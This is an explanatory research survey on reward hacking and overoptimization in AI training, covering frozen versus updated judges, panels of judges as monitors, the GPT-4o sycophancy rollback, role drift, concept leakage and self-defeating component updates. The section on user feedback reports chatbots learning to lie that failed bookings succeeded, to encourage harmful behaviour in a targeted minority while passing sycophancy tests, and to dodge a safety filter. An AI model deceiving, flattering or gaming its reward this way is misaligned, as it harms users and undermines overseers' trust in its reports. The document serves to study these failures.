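Training with the frozen judge made both models much worse. The damage to the Qwen model may be greater than the table suggests, because the five scores Hong and colleagues list for it average 29.2%, not 38.9%.

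Updating the judge prevented the collapse, yet its accuracy on a fixed test stayed close to 89.7% throughout. The updates apparently corrected errors on the policy's own responses, which that test didn't contain. But the method needs a checker that can recognize correct answers, and the updated judge beat that checker by only half a point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks with no checker, which most need a judge.

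Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied two such tasks, counselling and creative writing. They kept the reward model frozen and updated a list of penalties. Every five training steps, a large language model checked 32 responses for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller judge then deducted points for those flaws. On a counselling benchmark, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39 when training used the reward model alone, and peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84 when it also used the penalties. The model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have biased the result, but a different judge found a similar gap at the end of training, with scores of 3.59 without the penalties and 4.05 with them.

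Repairing the reward model once was not enough. Baldo and colleagues expanded its training data with about 15,000 pairs of responses that illustrated the discovered habits, then started again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy now exploited were new.

Repeated repair does better, though with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* log *k* to the gold score. In the numerical example, training to *d* = 8 in one round gives a gold score of 1.35, while four rounds of 2 each would give 5.78. This assumes that each new reward model is as useful from its starting point as the first one was.

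*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. Overoptimization shrank but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Training each reward model on the pooled data from every round worked best. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round also helped, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better judge. Gao's calculation instead assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped.

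A reward model can sometimes be retrained without new human ratings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it after every few policy updates, giving more weight to the existing examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarization and chatbot training.

### Several judges instead of one

Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different errors. If three judges each independently pass a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time, all three will pass it 0.1% of the time. If they err on the same answers, all three will still pass it 10% of the time.

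*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average of four models' verdicts as the reward for solving school mathematics problems. The reward became smoother, but with long training, accuracy still fell as the reward rose. This wasn't a fair test of independent judges, because one of the four was the model being trained. Averaging is also a weaker safeguard than requiring agreement, since fooling one judge badly enough can raise the average.

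Earlier reward models are not very independent either. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds, the average of the smaller models did little better than the latest one alone. With larger reward models, the average came close to the results from pooling all the data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes disagreement between judges part of the training signal, so that it can affect the reward instead of being averaged out.

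Separate judges can also check a training judge without supplying any reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with those on which GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree. A widening gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The comparison can't reveal errors that all the judges share, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did share errors in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Both models come from OpenAI, so a panel from three companies may be harder to fool.

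### Users as the source of reward

Unlike a single judge, users have different weaknesses, and a chatbot can often infer from the conversation what kind of person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on such users' ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds to get more positive ratings from users played by language models.

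In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A tool's error normally lowers the reward, but here it did only if the user heard about it, so training favoured hiding the error.

In another setting, users talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist. Only some of them gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

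Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data, although they did improve scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

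The simulated users were designed to have exploitable preferences, so we can't tell from these results how common such preferences are among real people. The trained models were also small and are now old. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether answers were correct. More recently, Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model in conversations with a simulated patient. The model's benchmark score again rose and then fell, but the reward came from the reward model, not the simulated patient.

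### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

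OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the handling of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the flattering reply scores 0.14 lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher, and training begins to favour it even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights. It also didn't publish a comparison with and without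 the new reward, so its account makes user ratings a likely cause but doesn't establish how much they contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The automated tests generally looked good too, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, largely because of the users' response. The release decision had the same weakness as the training, because it relied mainly on the same kind of approval that had helped to shape the update. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials went well.

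### Did the users change, or only the model?

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models playing the users were frozen, but their behaviour could still change. In a setting where users asked for advice about a risky choice, more of them took the harmful option after the chatbot had been trained. They were responding to new messages from the chatbot and, like any frozen component, would have responded to the old ones as before.

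Real people have no such guarantee. Someone who has had months of flattering replies might come to expect them and rate an honest reply lower than before. Training could then increase reward by making users easier to please as well as by pleasing them. But the GPT-4o episode provides no evidence that this happened. OpenAI's trial compared people's reactions to two models, which can show which model people prefer but not whether it changed them lastingly. The full release also lasted only about three days before the rollback began. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

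To find out whether users change, a company could randomly assign people to an older or a newer model for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same replies. If their ratings differed, the models they had used would have changed their judgement.

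## Do components keep their assigned jobs when all are trained together?

In end-to-end training, all the components learn from the final result, and a right answer earns the same reward whichever component did the work. This can lead to role drift, where a component comes to do a different job from the one its designers gave it. A frozen component can't drift this way because it doesn't learn. The clearest measurements come from small systems whose components' jobs are easy for people to check, such as finding the dogs in a photograph.

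### Finding, filtering and counting dogs

Neural module networks answer a question by turning it into a short program and running a small neural network for each step. To decide whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, for example, a component called "find" locates the dogs, and "filter" keeps the black ones. "Count" then counts both sets, and the sentence is true if the two numbers match. The components pass each other a list of probabilities, one for each box that an object detector draws on the picture.

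If the sentence is "all the dogs are black" and the picture shows a black dog and a white dog, "find" should give both dogs' boxes a probability near 1, and "filter" should keep only the black dog's. The counts are then 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. But a system can reach the right answer without dividing the work this way. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) describes one that correctly answered "false" although "find" had taken over part of the filtering and missed one of the dogs.

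How much this happens depends partly on the counter. The most flexible of the three counters tested reads the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to do some of the finding and filtering itself. When it does, little error remains to correct the components before it. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the counter still produced the right number.

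The simplest counter only adds up the probabilities. If "find" gives a dog a probability of 0.4, the total is 0.6 too low, and the gradient directly pushes that probability up. But this counter can also count a dog that isn't there, because twenty boxes with a probability of 0.05 each add up to one. A third counter learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and doesn't receive the visual features.

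Subramanian and colleagues wanted each component's output to match what a person would expect from its name, a property they call module-wise faithfulness. To measure it, annotators drew the correct boxes for 536 examples from NLVR2, a set of sentences about pairs of photographs. The F1 score combines the share of a component's boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes it found. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

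| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with the rest of the sentence hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

"Find" and "filter" learned their jobs through pretraining on a different dataset with labelled boxes. Hiding the rest of the sentence removed another way for "find" to do the work of "filter". In the phrase "red car", a language model's representation of "car" also contains some information about "red", so "find" can look for red cars directly, making "filter" unnecessary.

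The most accurate version was the least faithful, and more than quadrupling its faithfulness lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. But role drift probably doesn't explain all of the remaining gap to 0.89. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins, which suggests it often failed at its own job without taking on another.

On DROP, a set of questions about text passages, adding intermediate supervision for the components that pick out numbers and dates increased faithfulness without reducing accuracy. The faithfulness error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the performance score went from 65.3 to 65.7. The error of the "find" component also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although the added supervision didn't cover it.

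Leaving a component out can also shift work onto the others. To identify the longest touchdown in a football game report, "find" should select all the touchdowns and a sorting component should pick the longest. Without the sorting component, "find" has to do both jobs. Removing the sorting and comparison components raised the error from 6.5 to 8.4.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried a component that bypasses the rest and predicts the answer directly from the passage. Whenever the system uses this bypass, the components with narrower jobs miss out on training from that question. In a version that received no example programs, the bypass raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the error from 6.9 to 9.5.

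The evidence is mixed on whether a system copes better with new combinations of components when each component does its own job. On NLVR2, the researchers tested three versions on longer programs and unfamiliar combinations of steps, and the least faithful version tended to do best. On DROP, they trained the system on questions about maximums and tested it on minimums. Intermediate supervision raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3, probably because a component that has learned to pick out only the largest number can't help find the smallest. Role drift may therefore do little harm until a new question requires a job that a component has stopped doing.

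### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept bottleneck models have two components. The first predicts from an input a set of concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second receives only those predictions and uses them to predict the species. A person can inspect the concepts, correct a wrong one and rerun the second component.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the pair. Independent training is a form of pipeline training: the first component learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the species from the true concepts. Sequential training differs in that the second component learns from the first one's predictions. Joint training changes both components at once to minimize a combined loss, where a loss is a measure of error:

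*loss = species loss + λ × concept loss*

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. These are the error rates on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | |

Joint training looks better on both measures. But concept accuracy can't show whether the predictions carry anything besides the concepts.

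Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, so the true concept doesn't distinguish them. The first component gives black wings a probability *p* of 0.60 for one species and 0.61 for the other. Both round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. The second component can calculate 1000 × (*p* − 0.605), which is −5 for the first species and +5 for the second. The logistic function turns these scores into a 0.7% or 99.3% chance that the bird belongs to the second species, so the second component can identify the species from the second decimal place of *p*.

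Joint training can favour this because it adds so little to the concept loss, −log *p*, which is 0.51 at a probability of 0.60 and 0.49 at 0.61. Telling the species apart cuts the species loss from 0.69, for an even guess, to less than 0.01. Koh and colleagues set λ, the weight on the concept loss, to 0.01 for birds, which makes the difference in concept loss smaller still. The concept loss pushes both probabilities towards 1, but 0.98 and 0.99 can still distinguish the species.

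The harm appears when a person confirms that the wings are black and so sets the probability to 1. The score then jumps to 395, and the system assigns every bird to the second species. Accuracy drops from nearly 100% to 50%, even though the person was right about the wings.

Researchers call this information leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for it by training models with a single concept each. The jointly trained model predicted the label more accurately than the concept's true value alone would allow, while the independently and sequentially trained models were about as accurate as predictions from the true value. According to the paper, this is because only joint training gives the first component an incentive to learn about the label.

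### Leakage without joint training

Removing this incentive doesn't remove all the extra information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first component to recognize handwritten fours and fives. They then fixed its weights and trained a second component to predict from its outputs whether a digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a four or a five, so both concepts were always false. The second component should therefore have been right only 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

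The first component's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it carries some information about the image's position among all the digits, which is related to whether the digit is odd. The first component wasn't trained to convey this information, but the second learned to use it, so optimizing the second component gave the first's output a new function.

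Independent training avoids this because the second component learns only from true values of 0 and 1. But the second component then has to work with uncertain predictions unlike anything in its training, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by how much more a prediction reveals about the label than the true concept does:

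*leakage = max(0, [I(prediction; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))*

I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and H is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the label. In the bird example, the true concept gives no information about the species, the prediction gives 1 bit, and specifying the species takes 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. The full score averages the leakage over all concepts, and a companion score measures how much information the predictions give about one another.

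Across eight datasets, models with higher leakage tended to lose more accuracy when Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. But a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design, the ECBM, shows almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts.

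### Is leakage a fault?

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage comes from a flaw in the models' design. Training requires each output to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else, so in principle one output could encode the entire input. They add a training term that penalizes an output for differing from the value the concept alone would predict. In the bird example, this would push the outputs 0.60 and 0.61 together, since both species have black wings.

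Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover, so the model may encode clues about it in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change those clues as well.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs another source of information. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled outputs identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well as the first.

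That model also improved with simulated human corrections, because its training included an extra term called the intervention loss. This is the species loss computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value, so it would penalize the bird model that fails when somebody confirms the black wings. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unlabelled outputs hold whatever the concepts leave out about the label and if the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

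Four months later, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that these conditions don't guarantee that a correction helps. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already acknowledged that the result of a correction also depends on how the second component uses its inputs.

Verghese and colleagues point out that people usually correct a few concepts, while the intervention loss covers only the case where they correct all of them. Suppose the first component often misses black wings on one species, and the unlabelled outputs have learned to compensate. When somebody corrects the wings, those outputs still compensate and may push the answer too far the other way. Verghese and colleagues added a term that penalizes any rise in the loss as corrections accumulate, which made harmful partial corrections rarer and less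 severe.

The accuracy figures are good evidence that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. They are less reassuring to someone who reads the concepts to learn why the model chose an answer, because 500 unlabelled outputs may also have contributed to that answer. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that a model without leakage couldn't fully explain such decisions either.

### Agents that stop contributing

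Components that exchange text can drift much further from their jobs. ReMA, a 2025 system, divides mathematical reasoning between a meta-thinking agent, which plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent, which does the calculations. The two take turns, and every turn receives the same outcome reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that training turned the reasoning agent into what they call a lazy agent. It left some turns blank and in others summarized or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written.

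An agent's influence was measured by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its probabilities for the next turn changed. A small change means the next turn hardly depended on the blocked one. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, so moving the work to one agent brought no benefit. Telling the agents to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but only partly restored the reasoning agent's influence.

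Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each run's update by its number of turns. Suppose two runs start the same way and both succeed with an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other four. The reasoning agent's choice where the runs diverge gets a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/4 in the long one. Training therefore favours choices that lead to fewer turns. Early in training, runs with blank or copied replies were indeed shorter.

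This can only be part of the explanation. The paper claims that training also favors short runs when both runs fail, but its formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, the short run receives −1/2 and the long one −1/4, so training discourages the short run more. In addition, removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. One is for influence, averaged over turns with similar meanings so that it depends less on exact wording. The other applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts again. It is positive if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

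| System | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With ordinary training, two agents did worse than one. With Dr. MAMR, two agents did better, mainly on harder problems. With the larger model, the single agent was still slightly ahead on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the two added rewards, the one for influence mattered more. Removing it lowered the 7B model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 52.3% to 45.3%, while removing the reward for restarting lowered it to 50.6%.

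A turn can have a lot of influence without being useful, as when a mistake misleads the next turn. Dr. MAMR keeps the outcome reward, which should limit this problem, but an agent could still gain some reward for influential mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this kind of failure as "free-riding", in which one agent contributes almost nothing and receives equal credit. But ReMA's two agents are one model with two prompts, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The model learned to do nearly all the work under one of its prompts. Moonshot's serial collapse is similar, but its subagents were frozen, and the orchestrator learned not to delegate work to them.

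### The component that learns first

Components with separate weights can compete for the same job. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this inside single language models that combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Attention layers can access any earlier token directly. Recurrent layers compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which takes less compute but is less exact, so attention layers are better suited to retrieving details from far back in a text.

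Shen and colleagues trained small models to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. To find which layers retrieved the digits, they replaced one layer's output with its output for a different digit and measured how much the model's preference for the right digit fell. The recurrent layers had taken over most of the retrieval.

The standard loss for language models helps to explain why. The size of its gradient on the right digit's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that digit. With ten digits, a guessing model gives the right one a probability of 0.1, so the gradient is 0.9. If the recurrent layers learn faster and raise the probability to 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.1 for the whole model. The attention layers then have little error left to learn from, even if they could eventually do the job better.

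To test this, Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers partway through training. The attention layers' contribution to retrieval immediately rose sharply, and their gradients grew to about ten times those in a model without freezing. If the freeze began before about step 125, the attention layers continued to handle retrieval after the recurrent layers resumed learning; otherwise, the recurrent layers took over again. A larger share of long gaps in the training data also favoured the attention layers.

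The researchers then trained models of up to a billion parameters on ordinary text, freezing the recurrent layers for the first part of training. The largest model's score on RULER, a test on long texts, rose from 32.8% to 36.0%. But the improvement in language-modelling loss shrank from 0.020 in the smallest model to 0.006 in the largest, so the benefit for today's much larger hybrid models is uncertain.

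Pretraining may also explain part of the result with the dogs, because "find" and "filter" learned their assigned tasks before the counter could learn to work without them.

### When role drift appears

Components are most likely to drift from their assigned roles when they have spare capacity, when their interfaces can carry more information than the designers intended, and when training doesn't supervise their intermediate outputs.

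Spare capacity lets one component do another's work, as the flexible counter did, but a suitable training objective can keep that capacity from displacing the intended job. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs that mattered most to the leaky model with the five that mattered most to the independently trained one. On average, 4.3 matched with the intervention loss, about as many as between two independently trained models, but only 2.0 matched without it. Adding capacity for missing information doesn't reliably protect the labelled concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra output for an unlabelled concept, that output didn't consistently learn it and sometimes carried information about the labelled concepts instead.

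Two models that Parisini and colleagues trained with the same λ show the effect of the interface. Both were about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the task. One passed probabilities to its second component, and the other passed logits, the unbounded scores from which probabilities are usually computed. When the true concepts replaced the predictions, the model with probabilities lost no accuracy, while the model with logits fell 30 points short of what its second component could have achieved by training on true concepts. Rounding every prediction to 0 or 1 narrows the interface further and would block the trick with 0.60 and 0.61. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded concepts can carry unintended information when there are enough of them.

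More intermediate supervision generally reduces drift without eliminating it. As Parisini and colleagues raised λ, leakage fell to a minimum above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models sometimes learned the task poorly or leaked more again.

Teams of language-model agents often meet all of these conditions. Each model can usually do much of the others' work, free text can carry almost any information, and an outcome reward doesn't score the messages between agents. Role drift should therefore be common among agents trained this way, but direct evidence is still limited. Zhang and colleagues tested only one two-agent design with shared weights, on mathematics problems that a single capable model can solve alone.

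## Can improving one component make the whole system worse?

In pipeline training, each component learns from its own objective, so a reward for the final answer can't train it to do another component's job. Developers can also improve one component at a time and check it on its own test. But improving a component's score on that test doesn't always improve the system, and sometimes makes it worse.

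### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied systems in which an upstream model passes its output to a downstream model. They call an update to the upstream model a self-defeating improvement if that model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse on its test, even after it is retrained on the new outputs.

The retraining condition excludes the simplest kind of breakage. Suppose a depth model always reports distances 2 metres too long, and a braking model has learned to subtract 2 metres. Correcting the depth model makes the car brake too early, but retraining the braking model solves the problem.

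To explain the cases that retraining doesn't solve, Wu and colleagues split the gap between the downstream model's error and the lowest possible error into three parts:

*gap = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error*

The upstream error is the error that would remain even if the downstream model used its inputs as well as possible. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike. A downstream model that identifies breeds would then lose the details it needs.

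The downstream approximation error arises when the type of downstream model the developers chose can't express the best rule. Suppose an upstream model estimates patients' temperatures, and a downstream alarm can learn only one cut-off, above which it sounds. The upstream model misreads dangerously low temperatures as very high ones, so a single cut-off catches both. If an improved version reads low temperatures correctly, the alarm needs a second cut-off to catch them, which it can't learn.

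The downstream estimation error comes from limited data or imperfect training. Suppose the alarm can learn two cut-offs, but none of the six patients in its training data has a low temperature. Training then can't determine where to put the lower cut-off, which the alarm didn't need before the upstream model improved.

When a system has two upstream models, part of the upstream error is a compatibility error, which arises when one model isn't the best complement to the other. Suppose a camera model misses the 20% of pedestrians who are in shadow, a radar model misses the 10% who are standing still, and no pedestrian is in both groups. The car stops if either model detects someone, so the system misses nobody. An updated camera model finds everyone in shadow but misses the same 10% as the radar model. The update halves the camera model's miss rate but raises the system's from 0 to 10%. Retraining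 the component that combines the two outputs can't help, because both models now give the same output for a person standing still as for an empty road.

### Better depth estimates and worse detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. Its first model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula converts this into depth:

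*depth = C / disparity*

The constant *C* depends on the cameras. If it is 400, an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and an object 40 metres away by 10. Underestimating both shifts by one pixel makes the near object appear 0.26 metres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres. A model trained to minimize depth error will therefore concentrate on distant objects, while one trained to minimize disparity error will do better on near ones.

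The original model was trained to minimize depth error and the improved one to minimize disparity error, which the test also measured. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. Within 20 metres it fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but at greater distances it rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2.

The system turns the depths into a cloud of 3D points, and separate detectors use it to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two designs for these detectors and retrained them for each depth model. The scores are average precision, which reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The pedestrian scores cover only people within 20 metres.

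| Target and detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | Perfect depth data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Frustum PointNet's pedestrian score was the only one that didn't fall on the first measure, but it dropped from 50.5 to 48.3 on a second measure, which compares positions as seen from above.

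Wu and colleagues attribute the drop for cars to upstream error, because most cars are far away, where the new depth model is worse. That drop is only about a point, so repeated training runs might have changed it. The seven-point drop for pedestrians is harder to dismiss and needs a different explanation, because the depth estimates had improved at the distances in the test. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier points from distant pedestrians probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

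To check this, the researchers trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres. The improved depth model now raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. For Point-RCNN, though, this only restored the system to about its performance before any improvements.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the general problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, calling it the CACE principle, for "changing anything changes everything". A machine-learning model mixes its inputs, so when one input changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. They extended the principle to training settings, the choice of data and almost every other adjustment. They based it on experience running such systems, not on an experiment.

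"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" warns about correction cascades. Suppose a company has a model that predicts bicycle delivery times. To predict van delivery times, a developer adds a second model that corrects the first, and later a third that corrects the second for night deliveries. Each added model is trained to correct the errors of the one before it, so making the bicycle model more accurate can make the van predictions worse. The result can be an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single component harms the system.

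The owner of a model may not know which components depend on it, because other teams can read its predictions from a log without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access and using a frozen copy of the model's output until the developers have checked the new version. The frozen copy can go out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions.

### The dispute over end-to-end training

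If separate objectives cause these problems, an obvious remedy is to train the whole system on the final objective. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip company NVIDIA trained a neural network to steer a car from camera images, using only a human driver's steering angle as the training signal. The network learned to detect useful road features without labels for them. Bojarski and colleagues argued that people choose intermediate objectives, such as detecting lane markings, for ease of interpretation, which doesn't guarantee the best driving.

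In the system with two cameras, end-to-end training would use the car detector's errors to train the depth model, which could then learn to be accurate at long range. But the pedestrian detector needs accuracy at short range, so somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each detector's errors. Wu and colleagues add that joint training is often impractical, because a cloud provider may own one of the models, or one may need updating every few hours and another only rarely.

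#### Training that slows down or gets stuck

Glasmachers argued in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) that joint training can fail even when each component is easy to train alone. His simplest experiment used a network with 94 weights that had to compress one of ten symbols into four units and then reproduce it. He chained several copies and trained the whole chain to output the original symbol. Each added copy made training take roughly ten times as long. With five copies, eight of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

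He then attached such networks to the output of a standard classifier for handwritten digits, which reached about 99.3% accuracy by itself. With two attached, only three runs in ten learned to recognize every digit, and with four, no run learned anything. The gradient reaching the classifier passes through every later component, and while those components are untrained, it carries almost no useful direction.

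In a third experiment, a simulated robot had to plan five moves on a small grid. One component learned to predict what each move would do, and another learned to choose moves using those predictions. They succeeded in 47 of 100 runs when trained together. In the rest, the robot settled into turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Training worked reliably when the predictor was trained first, on random moves, and the chooser second.

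Glasmachers acknowledged that his examples were contrived. Developers now routinely train networks with far more layers end to end, so the experiments show that joint training can fail, but not that it usually does. In the digit experiment, starting the classifier with well-tuned filters made little difference when the networks attached to it still started with random weights. Today's agent systems, by contrast, start with already capable language models.

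#### A label that carries too little information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, found a failure that doesn't depend on training getting stuck. Each example was a set of *k* images, each showing one sloping line. An upward line counts as +1 and a downward line as −1, and the correct answer is the product of the *k* values. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores.

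The system learned quickly when the first network also received the correct slope for each image. When trained only on the final answer, the system learned with one or two images but made no progress with three, even with eight times as many training steps.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the system multiplies its guesses about the images, and each guess so far has a correlation of 0.1 with the true slope. The product is informative about one image only to the extent that the guesses about the others are right. The gradient signal for each image is therefore multiplied by 0.1 for every other image in the set, falling to a tenth with two images and a hundredth with three. The random variation between examples doesn't shrink in the same way, so it soon outweighs the signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the signal falls exponentially with *k* in an idealized version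 of the task.

#### How many examples each approach needs

The amount of data matters most when a system must almost never fail, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. A developer who tests only the whole system needs on the order of *N* examples to confirm that it fails less than once in *N* cases.

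Named components can reduce that number if an accident requires several of them to fail at once. Suppose three components each fail once in a million cases, and a failure in one makes a failure in the next at most 1.1 times as likely. The chance that all three fail is then at most:

*1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸*

Nobody could collect enough examples to test that figure directly, but by their formula, about 16 million examples with no failures in any component are enough to establish all three component rates with 95% confidence.

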